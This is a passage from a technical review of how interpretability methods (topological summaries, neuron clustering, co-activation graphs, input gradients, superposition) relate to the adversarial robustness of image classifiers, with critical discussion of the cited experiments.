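They call the connections with the lowest values under-optimised and keep between 2.5% and 30% of the connections in the layers they study, depending on the network. They use the same connections for every image, but the strength of each depends on the image's activations. They then compute a persistence diagram from the components and train a detector on the diagrams of ordinary images to flag any image whose diagram looks unusual.

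However, the formula does not quite measure neglect, because it ranks weights that training shrank as more neglected than weights that training left unchanged. A weight that stays at 0.1 throughout training has a magnitude increase of 0, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 has an increase of −0.4. On MNIST, where the method keeps only the lowest 2.5%, the chosen connections are probably ones that training weakened.

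The detector works fairly well. Goibert and colleagues tested it on four image datasets against PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and an attack that uses only the network's outputs. On images of house numbers attacked with a weak version of PGD, it had an AUROC of 0.873, while two established detectors had 0.776 and 0.712. It performed about as well as the established detectors on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it beat one of them against PGD, but both were almost useless against the other two attacks.

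The researchers also gave a detector the strengths of the same connections without computing a persistence diagram. This worked reasonably well in small networks but not in larger ones, so the topological summary seems to help. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, detection worked better with under-optimised connections than with well-optimised ones.

These results show that the connections carry information about attacks, but the paper goes further and calls them a source of vulnerability. To support this, it offers an argument about paths. In a ReLU network, the rate at which the score for class $k$ changes with pixel $j$ is a sum over the active paths between them:

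$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{\text{active paths } \alpha}\ \prod_{\ell} w_\ell(\alpha)$$

Each active path from a pixel to the score contributes the product of its weights to the score's rate of change with respect to that pixel. Large rates of change make a network easier to attack, so the paper suggests that removing connections could help by leaving fewer active paths. But removing a connection can also increase the rate of change, because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel out. If one path contributes 2 and another contributes −1.9, the total is 0.1, and removing the second path raises it to 2.

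Goibert and colleagues tested their explanation for adversarial examples directly by removing about two-thirds of the connections in a small MNIST network, which seemed to improve accuracy under PGD. They say only that some removal "might be helpful", and note that earlier studies of sparse networks reached no clear conclusion. The evidence for their explanation is therefore still mainly successful detection, though the explanation is more specific than Gebhart and Schrater's.

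### Estimating test accuracy from the training data

In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020) used persistent homology to score whole networks, aiming to predict the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on its training images and on new images from the same source. A large gap usually means the network has memorised details of its training images.

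Their graph uses correlations between activations over the training images. In a convolutional layer, they first average each filter's outputs over all positions in the image. They then look for holes in the graph, like the one in the ring of four neurons, and compute two averages over the $C$ holes they find:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(d_i-b_i), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{b_i+d_i}{2}$$

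Here $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the distances at which hole $i$ appears and disappears. The average life, $\lambda$, measures how long the holes last, and the average midlife, $\mu$, measures where on the distance scale they occur. The hole in the ring has a life of 0.4 and a midlife of 0.7. Corneanu and colleagues fit a straight-line formula that predicts the gap from these averages, then subtract the predicted gap from the network's training accuracy.

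The tests covered networks for recognising objects, detecting facial movements and labelling each pixel of a scene. Varying the training settings and the amount of training data produced generalisation gaps of different sizes. Across these tasks, the gap had an average correlation of −0.76 with the holes' life and 0.82 with their midlife, so holes tended to last longer and form at shorter distances in networks that generalised well.

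When the researchers fitted the formula to all but one of the trained networks and applied it to the remaining one, the average error was 8.45 percentage points for recognizing objects, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for labeling scenes. They describe this as being as accurate as using a labeled test set, which seems too generous. If a network's true accuracy is 80%, a random test set of 10,000 images would estimate it with a standard error of only 0.4 points.

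The method also needs test sets at the start, because fitting the formula requires networks whose gaps are already known. It can be much less accurate for a dataset left out of the fitting. For one four-layer convolutional network, the average error was 5.2 points when CIFAR-10 was left out but 22.5 points when CIFAR-100 was left out.

Ballester and colleagues extended the method to larger networks by repeatedly sampling 3,000 neurons. They used 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on house numbers, all from a competition to predict generalisation. They measured success with $R^2$:

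$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula, $y_i$ is a network's true gap, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted gap and $\bar{y}$ is the average gap. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average for every network gives 0. A negative value means the predictions are worse than using the average.

| Method | $R^2$, CIFAR-10 networks | $R^2$, house-number networks |
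|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Competition winner: accuracy on altered images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Competition winner: consistency of internal representations | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Competition winner: graph of internal representations | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Persistent homology came second in both cases. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it was well behind a method that tests how well the network performs on altered images and requires no theory about the network's internal structure.

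Depth explains some of the topological method's success. The number of layers strongly influenced the generalisation gap, and Ballester and colleagues found that the persistence summaries clearly separated the networks by depth. A predictor could therefore do well just by detecting each network's depth. But among networks of the same depth, those with higher and less varied deaths tended to have smaller gaps, so depth does not seem to explain everything.

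They suggest this is because later deaths mean weaker correlations between neurons. A network whose neurons respond to different things may have learned more features and so generalise better. The idea is reasonable, but they also describe such networks as having more expressive power, which a network also needs to memorise its training images. Testing the idea would require training networks to have more or less correlated neurons and checking whether the gap changed.

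Neither study shows that topology predicts robustness. The generalisation gap concerns only new images from the same source as the training images, and a network can generalise well yet fail under attack. The ordinary VGG-16 in Zhang and colleagues' study of neuron sensitivity, for example, got almost every image wrong under PGD. Detecting adversarial images doesn't show which of two networks is harder to attack either, because a detector might work perfectly on a network that is wrong every time it is attacked.

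### Dividing a network into clusters

Clustering identifies particular sets of neurons, information that a persistence diagram discards. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for sets with strong internal connections and weak connections to the rest of the network. Their graph uses only the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't depend on any input. In convolutional networks, each point in the graph is a whole channel, the grid of outputs from one filter.

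They judge a division into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster $X_i$. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the connection weights of every neuron in the cluster, so connections inside the cluster are counted twice. A low n-cut means most of the weight is inside clusters.

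Suppose the numbers from the first four-neuron example are now weights, with A and C in one layer and B and D in the next. The weight is 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between C and D, 0.3 between B and C, and 0 between A and D. If the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}, only the connection between B and C crosses. The clusters' volumes are 2.1 and 1.9, so the n-cut is 0.3/2.1 + 0.3/1.9, or about 0.30. If the clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}, every connection crosses and the n-cut is 2. Dividing by volume discourages clusters of a single neuron. Separating A from the other three gives an n-cut of about 1.29.

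Checking every possible division would take far too long in a real network, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It assigns each neuron $i$ a number $u_i$ and tries to make this sum small:

$$\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the absolute weight between neurons $i$ and $j$. Strongly connected neurons therefore get similar numbers. The method fixes the overall size of the numbers and rules out giving every neuron the same one. In the example, A, B, C and D get numbers proportional to 1, 0.74, −0.82 and −1.11, so splitting them at zero gives the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}.

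To find more than two clusters, the method computes several eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian. Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron. A neuron's numbers serve as its coordinates, and a standard algorithm groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

### Are the clusters more than chance?

Any uneven set of weights will produce some clustering. To account for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks the same way. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than most of the shuffled ones, its clusters depend on how training arranged the weights, not only on their sizes.

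Most networks were divided into 12 clusters, so the highest possible n-cut was 12, with lower values meaning stronger clustering. Fully connected networks started at 10.2 to 10.4 before training and usually became more clustered as they learned to classify digits or clothing. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were often unusually clustered compared with their shuffled versions. Small convolutional networks gave mixed results. All six of the larger networks trained on ImageNet were more clustered than at least 99% of their shuffled versions.

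Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network do different jobs. To test this, they made images with two digits side by side. In one task, both digits were the same and the network had to identify the digit. In another, the digits could differ and the network had to add them, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Adding requires the network to read both digits, so it could use a separate group of neurons for each half of the image.

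Relative to their shuffled versions, the networks that added digits were more clustered than those that named them, though their n-cuts were not lower in absolute terms. This is consistent with different clusters doing different jobs, but it doesn't show that one cluster processed the left digit and another the right. The adding task was also harder (about 92% accuracy, compared with 99%), which could have affected the weights in other ways.

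### Testing what clusters do

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters have distinct functions. They reasoned that if a cluster performs a necessary task that no other cluster can do, removing it should harm the network. If it performs only one task, its neurons should respond to similar things. They called these properties importance and coherence, respectively.

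The researchers built graphs from either weights or correlations between activations, and split each cluster by layer. They compared each resulting group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. To measure importance, they ablated each group and recorded how much performance fell. To measure coherence, they checked whether a group's neurons shared a preferred feature, using methods such as feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates chosen neurons.

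Removing a whole group of neurons, as in Amjad and colleagues' experiments, leaves fewer neurons to compensate for the loss. This effect should be larger for a cluster than for a random group, because a random group is less likely to contain every neuron that performs a function.

Important groups turned up among the clusters more often than chance would predict, but the clusters were not always more important on average. These findings are compatible because the main statistic gives extra weight to groups that rank near the top:

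$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a group's fractional rank among its random counterparts, with values near 0 for the most important groups. If clusters were no different from random groups, $F$ would be about 0.98. Suppose half the clusters in a network are more important than all 19 random groups ($p = 0.025$) and the other half are less important than all of them ($p = 0.975$). Their average rank is the same as for random groups, but $F$ is about 1.86. A high $F$ can therefore mean that a few clusters matter a great deal while many others matter very little.

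The clusters were reliably more coherent than random groups, but only for features other than the class label. This fits the work on class selectivity, in which neurons could be useful without preferring any one class. Even clustering by weights alone, without using neurons' responses to images, produced important and coherent groups.

By Harding's criteria, importance is evidence that the network uses a group of neurons, and coherence is evidence that its neurons carry similar information. A group that passes both tests is a good place to look for a function, but the tests do not identify the function. Hod and colleagues designed them to work without human judgement, so someone still has to work out what the group does by examining the neurons and checking how they interact. Cammarata and colleagues, whom they cite, did this by hand and found a group that recognises cars by combining neurons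 for different car parts.

### Neurons that are active together

Like Corneanu and colleagues' method, co-activation graphs use correlations between activations, but to find groups of neurons instead of holes. Horta and colleagues introduced them in 2021 to study image classifiers. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) applies them to reinforcement learning policies, which are networks trained to choose actions that earn rewards.

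Gross and Spieker first use a model checker, a program that works through the states a policy can reach and calculates the exact probability of an outcome. It can determine, for example, whether the chance of reaching an unsafe state is below 10%. They then collect the states relevant to this question and draw a co-activation graph for them. They can see how the relationships between neurons change by drawing separate graphs for different sets of states, such as critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference, and the rest.

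They divide each graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for a division with high modularity:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

For each community $c$, $L_c is the total strength of the connections inside it, and $K_c$ is its volume, as in the n-cut. $m$ is the total strength of all connections in the graph. Each connection's strength is now a correlation. Modularity is the share of connection strength inside communities minus the share expected by chance, given how strongly each neuron is connected. With the same connection strengths as in the n-cut example, the communities {A, B} and {C, D} contain 85% of the total. About 50% is expected by chance, so the modularity is 0.35.

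Gross and Spieker also rank neurons with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages. A neuron scores highly if it correlates strongly with other neurons that score highly. They treat this score as a measure of a neuron's importance, but it is quite different from importance in Hod and colleagues' sense. The fog neuron from the earlier example could have a high PageRank if many other neurons also responded to fog, even though removing it would not change the network's answers.

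The same problem affects communities. Neurons may be active together because they work on the same task, or only because they respond to the same property of the input. The model checker provides the evidence of the policies' safety before anyone draws the graph. A graph that looks different in critical states may suggest which neurons the policy uses to handle danger, but confirming this would require changing those neurons and checking the policy again.

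### Do clusters predict robustness?

Filan and colleagues measured structure, and Hod and colleagues measured function. Neither showed whether clustered networks are more robust. They might be, because separate clusters could stop a disturbance from spreading through the network. But if only one cluster can perform a necessary task, an attacker who disrupts it could cause a mistake that a network with more overlap would avoid.

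An n-cut gives one score per network, so researchers could compare it with accuracy on disturbed images, as Dong and colleagues compared coverage with robustness. They would have to allow for differences in training, because dropout and removing weak connections both affect clustering and might independently affect robustness.

Filan and colleagues also changed clustering directly by penalising, during training, the eigenvalues that measure how hard the graph is to divide. In a small MNIST network, this made the neurons more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Researchers could test whether training for clusters changes robustness by varying the penalty and comparing the networks under attack and under ordinary disturbances such as noise. But the penalty would also change other properties of the weights, as the selectivity penalty did in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, so any difference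 in robustness might not be due to the clusters.

To connect robustness with function, researchers would have to track individual clusters in the same experiment. They could measure which clusters change most when an image is disturbed, reset those clusters to their activations on the clean image, and check whether the network gives the correct answer again. If resetting a cluster that detects edges corrected more mistakes on noisy images than resetting random groups of the same size, the cluster's function would help explain why noise causes those mistakes.

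## Whether robust training makes networks easier to interpret

Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack and often seems to make them easier to interpret. A map of the pixels that most affect a robust network's answer can look like the object in the photograph, whereas the same map for an ordinary network looks mostly like noise. This could mean that robust networks rely on the same features people do, or only that their maps look nicer.

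### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce its loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst disturbed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a disturbance no larger than $\varepsilon$. The inner part of the formula is a search for the disturbance that raises the loss most, usually a few steps of PGD. The outer part updates the weights to lower the loss on the disturbed image. Each update can change which disturbance is worst, so the search has to start again, and training takes several times as much computation as it would without the search.

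Robust training also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, it classified 95.0% of clean images correctly but none under their largest attack. Adversarial training with small disturbances raised accuracy under that attack to 20.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 90.3%. With disturbances four times as large, accuracy was 58.3% under attack and 76.0% on clean images.

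Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean images when there are few training images, especially for handwritten digits. With more data, this benefit disappeared and robust networks became less accurate than ordinary ones.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable, using an invented task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first number in each input equals $y$ with a probability of 95% and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the remaining $d$ numbers follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each is only weakly related to the class.

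Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.04. The sign of any one weak number matches the class only 51.6% of the time. But the average of the weak numbers has a mean of $0.04y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99.99% of the time. To get the highest accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the average and largely ignore the first number.

Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.08. Shifting all the weak numbers against the true class moves their average from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$, so the classifier that relies on that average is almost always wrong. The first number is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this number is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

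Tsipras and colleagues showed that any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under this attack. They also proved that, for a simple linear classifier, ordinary training leads to the fragile solution and adversarial training to the robust one. These results may not hold for real photographs, because they depend on a task in which no reliable feature is also highly accurate.

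### What input gradients show

An input gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which a network's loss or its score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers can display these values as an image, often called a saliency map.

In the invented task, a linear classifier's input gradient is its list of weights. The classifier that averages the weak numbers has a gradient spread thinly over 10,000 inputs, while the robust classifier's gradient falls entirely on the first number, which a person would also pick out.

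Something similar could happen in image classifiers. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible increase in the loss is approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

A robust network has to keep the total size of its gradient small, so it cannot be sensitive to thousands of pixels that each provide a little evidence. According to Noack and colleagues, it should reserve its limited sensitivity for features that survive an attack. In their maps for handwritten digits, dark spots beside a 3 mark where added strokes would turn it into another digit.

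Tsipras and colleagues add a reason why the result should look sensible to people. Researchers choose disturbances that people barely notice, so a network trained to ignore them becomes insensitive to some of the same changes as a person. But the network can still rely on different evidence than a person does.

### Features that people do not perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but people do not perceive. Ordinary training does not favor a dog's ears over such a pattern if both predict the label equally well. Attacks work by reversing these patterns, and adversarial training discourages reliance on them.

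They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network computes it, and rescale each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature's ordinary and robust usefulness are

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A feature is useful if $\rho$ is positive. A useful feature is robust if $\gamma$ is also positive, and non-robust otherwise. In the invented task, the first number has a $\rho$ of 0.90 and a $\gamma$ of 0.82. The average of the weak numbers has a higher $\rho$, 0.97, but its $\gamma$ is −0.97, so under attack it points to the wrong class almost as reliably as it points to the right one without an attack.

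To test this on real images, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they tried to keep only the features that an adversarially trained (robust) network uses. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the robust network's last hidden layer, then gave it the training image's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy on the original test images and also resisted attacks. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's activations, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

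The other experiment used only non-robust features. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", and to a person every label in the set appeared wrong. Yet networks trained on these images correctly classified many of the original test images, so the small alterations must have contained real information about the assigned classes.

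In one version, they chose the wrong classes at random. Altering an image towards "cat" might then have also added a trace of a cat's visible features. In another, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". A network that learned this rule from visible features would label the dogs in the test set as cats, so the trained network's correct answers are harder to explain without non-robust features.

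These experiments are good evidence that useful non-robust features exist and that ordinary networks can learn them. Two networks may learn the same features, which helps explain why an attack on one often fools the other. But these features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit them, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause.

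People may also be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They performed well above chance on most of the images.

### Do neurons keep their meaning under attack?

Input gradients concern pixels, so they don't show whether the neurons inside a robust network are easier to understand. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, examined the neurons directly. They altered each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each intended to make three networks assign it a different wrong class. They then compared the real and adversarial images that activated each neuron most strongly.

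On ordinary photographs, one neuron in VGG-16 appeared to detect birds' heads. On adversarial images, it responded to various other objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, but not to real birds that the attack had disguised. Neurons that seemed to detect more specific objects were generally more likely to match the network's wrong answer than the content of the image.

The researchers then retrained the networks with a loss that had three parts:

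$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(x') + 0.1\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2$$

The first two parts of the training objective are the losses on a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$. The third penalises differences between the activations, $\phi$, that the two images produce in the last convolutional layer. After this training, the clean and adversarial images that most activated a neuron usually showed similar things.

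In VGG-16, the average distance between an adversarial image's activations and those of real images in its original class fell from 1.26 to 0.99 times the typical distance between images in that class. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the third part of the loss directly rewards it. The experiment doesn't show how much adversarial training would have reduced the distance without that part.

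Retraining moderately reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images, from 66.4% to 64.2%, and raised its accuracy on the adversarial images from almost zero to 46.4%. But those images were designed to fool the networks as they were before retraining. When the researchers used a simple one-step attack on the retrained ResNet-18 itself, its accuracy was 20.7% for the smallest changes to the images and 3.6% for changes five times as large. The neurons may therefore have kept their meaning only because the adversarial images weren't designed to fool the retrained networks. Testing this would require attacking the retrained network and examining its neurons again.

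Retraining could also make adversarial images harder to detect. Before retraining, Dong, Su and colleagues could detect these images by their unusual activations, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.93. When a network's activations barely change under attack, such a detector has less signal to use, even though the network's neurons are easier to label.

### Training for readable gradients

If interpretability itself makes networks robust, then training a network to have readable gradients should protect it from attacks. Noack and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the ordinary loss:

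$$L(x) \;-\; \lambda_d\cos\big(J(x),\,I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m\lVert J(x)\rVert$$

$J(x)$ is the input gradient of the correct class's score, and $I(x)$ is a target map that the gradient should resemble. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the last term keeps the gradient small. The two $\lambda$s set the strength of each term.

The target maps came from an adversarially trained network. Some were the network's plain gradients, and others were made with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of an image to produce a cleaner map. As a control, the researchers scrambled the pixels of some maps, which destroyed the picture but kept the values. They also compared their method with Jacobian regularisation, which shrinks the gradients of all the class scores without using a target.

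The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255.

| Training | Clean images | Attack, 4 steps | Attack, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Small gradients only (Jacobian regularisation) | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Scrambled SmoothGrad maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
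| Plain maps from a robust network | 85.4% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| SmoothGrad maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Under the weaker attack, the scrambled maps account for about 28 of the 46 percentage points gained over ordinary training. They contain no picture, so this part of the gain probably comes from smaller gradients. The intact maps add another 17 points, which smaller gradients do not explain.

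An experiment on handwritten digits separated the two effects more clearly. As Noack and colleagues scrambled more of each map, accuracy under attack fell from 66.9% with intact maps to 54.4% with fully scrambled ones. The gradients also became smaller, which should have made the networks more robust, so the content of the maps must have mattered.

But the content may have helped because it came from a robust network, not because people could read it. SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network sometimes picked out recognisable parts, such as a bird's head and neck, but worked no better than scrambled maps. A map from a robust network shows which pixels a robust solution depends on, and copying that dependence could make the new network more robust even if people found the map meaningless.

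Noack and colleagues reply that copying doesn't fully explain the results, since SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than plain ones from the same robust network. On handwritten digits, networks trained on SmoothGrad maps scored 11.5% under the strongest attack, slightly above the 10.9% scored by the better of the two adversarially trained networks. However, SmoothGrad averages the robust network's gradients over many nearby inputs, so its maps may also contain more information about how that network behaves. The researchers judged readability by looking at the maps and did not measure how well people understood them.

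Noack and colleagues describe two other studies that approached the question differently. Chan and colleagues trained a network so that its gradients contained enough information to reconstruct a natural image, and it resisted some PGD attacks. Lanfredi and colleagues worked with two classes and encouraged each gradient to point towards the nearest example of the other class, which made networks more robust than ordinary training did. They took their target from the data instead of from a robust network's maps, so copying is a less likely explanation. But a direction towards the other class is useful for classification regardless of how it looks.

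Noack and colleagues tested their networks only with PGD, an attack that uses gradients to choose how to perturb the input. Training that reshapes gradients could make such an attack fail without making the network robust. Testing with attacks that use only the network's outputs would help rule this out.

### Links claimed in a survey

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed over 300 works and concluded that interpretability and adversarial robustness are closely linked. It listed four connections between them, based on different kinds of evidence.

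| Claimed link | Main support in the survey |
|---|---|
| More interpretable networks are more robust | Another survey, and experiments that mostly restrict input gradients |
| More robust networks are more interpretable | Experiments with robust networks |
| Interpretability tools can help create attacks | Demonstrations of such attacks |
| Adversarial examples can help interpret networks | Studies that use them to examine features and neurons |

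The first claim is the least secure, because penalties on input gradients make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input and so can improve robustness even if readability plays no part. Noack and colleagues' scrambled maps show how large the effect of such penalties can be.

The second claim has better support. Räuker and colleagues report that Engstrom and colleagues found improvements in several properties related to interpretability, including feature visualisation for individual neurons. Other studies found that robust networks were better for generating images, modelling human vision and learning new tasks, but a network can be useful in these ways without anyone knowing how it works.

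The other two claims are that each field's tools are useful to the other, not that robustness causes interpretability. An attack can still be a demanding test of an explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron responds to two unrelated objects. If adding one of them to a photograph makes the network behave as if the other were there, the explanation has correctly predicted the effect of a new input. Räuker and colleagues note that researchers have used such neurons in attacks.

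### A clear picture and a faithful explanation

The main objection to treating readable gradients as explanations is that an image can look right to people without describing the network's computation. Recognizing a dog in a gradient map does not test whether the map describes that computation. Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretability methods produce hypotheses, and that plausible explanations often fail simple checks.

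An input gradient accurately describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, but different computations can respond in the same way. Suppose one network multiplies two inputs and another adds them. When both inputs are 1, each network's gradient is (1, 1). If the first input changes to 0, the multiplying network outputs 0 and the adding network outputs 1, a difference that their identical gradients don't reflect.

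Ilyas and colleagues give a good but partial answer to the charge that the clearer maps are merely cosmetic. If an ordinary network uses patterns that people cannot perceive, its noisy map may be accurate, and a method that cleans up the map hides what the network relies on. They conclude that explanations can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if researchers change how they train the network. Robust training changes which features the network uses, so a clearer map is not necessarily less faithful. Their argument does not show how the network combines those features.

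Robust features also aren't always the right ones. A classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them. Grass covers much of the photograph, and tiny changes to the pixels don't remove it, so adversarial training would do little to stop the network from using it. The network could resist attacks and still fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. A readable map might at least reveal the problem by highlighting the grass.

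Barez and colleagues' test, in which people use an explanation to predict a network's behaviour, would be fairer than asking whether the network's maps look good. The test would need to include photographs that the network misclassifies, because people can guess most of a good classifier's correct answers without an explanation.

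## Features that share neurons

Adversarial training may make networks both harder to attack and easier to interpret because it changes how they store features. Superposition lets a layer of 500 neurons represent more than 500 features by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also becomes weakly active. An attacker might be able to combine enough of these weak activations to change the network's output. If so, the amount of overlap would both predict and explain how easy a network is to attack.

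### Why sparse features can share

Superposition works when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Few photographs contain a dog's snout, and far fewer contain both a snout and a church steeple, so a network can use the same neurons to represent both features and rarely confuse them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either present (1) or absent (0). The network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and reads them back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is present, $h$ is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, $h$ is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The readings are wrong only when both features are present, because the features cancel out and both readings are 0.

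Suppose each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are then present on 0.25% of inputs, and the average squared error, summed over the two features, is 0.005. If the network stored the first feature perfectly and always treated the second as absent, the error would be 0.05. Sharing gives a lower error than this alternative as long as each feature is present on fewer than half of the inputs.

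The ReLU is essential here because a linear readout, which can only multiply $h$ by a number and add a constant, explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Many probes are linear, so a low probe score does not prove that a network lacks the information.

Superposition can also make neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features lie at right angles to each other and at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. Measures of single neurons, such as class selectivity, therefore can't show how much a network's features overlap.

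### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but they can be 120° apart. If each has length 1, the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network adds up the three directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, to get a point in the plane. To read the first feature, it takes the dot product of this point with the first direction:

$$\text{reading}_1 = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

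If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the three readings are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If all three features have a value of 0.8, their directions cancel out, and the network's output is the same as when no feature is present.

Now suppose an attacker changes the inputs by $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. The first reading shifts by $d_1 - 0.5\,d_2 - 0.5\,d_3$. Without overlap, it would shift by $d_1$ alone. How much the overlap helps the attacker depends on the limit placed on the attack:

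- If the limit is on Euclidean size, the square root of $d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2$, the best attack makes the changes proportional to 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The largest shift is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 0.25}$, or about 1.22, times what it would be without overlap.
- If each input can change by up to a fixed amount, the attacker can use all of that amount on every input. The largest shift is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, or twice what it would be without overlap.

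With a limit of 0.1 per input, for example, the attacker can lower the first feature from 0.8 to 0.7 and raise the other two from 0 to 0.1. The first reading falls to 0.6 instead of 0.7. ReLU doesn't prevent this, because the reading is still positive.

The effect grows with the number of features per dimension, $r$. If all the directions have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible, the largest shift under a Euclidean limit is $\sqrt{r}$ times what it would be without overlap. The triangle has 1.5 features per dimension, which gives 1.22, and five features per dimension would give 2.24. Independent random noise in the inputs also has $\sqrt{r}$ times its usual effect on a reading. But noise rarely lines up with the worst direction, so an attack of the same size shifts the reading much more.

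### Overlap and attacks in small networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each feature in the list $x$ was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ holds one constant per feature. When features were rarely zero, the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions and ignored the rest. When features were zero more often, the networks first stored them in opposite pairs, as in the example with one number, and then packed them more tightly. One network with two dimensions arranged five feature directions in a pentagon.

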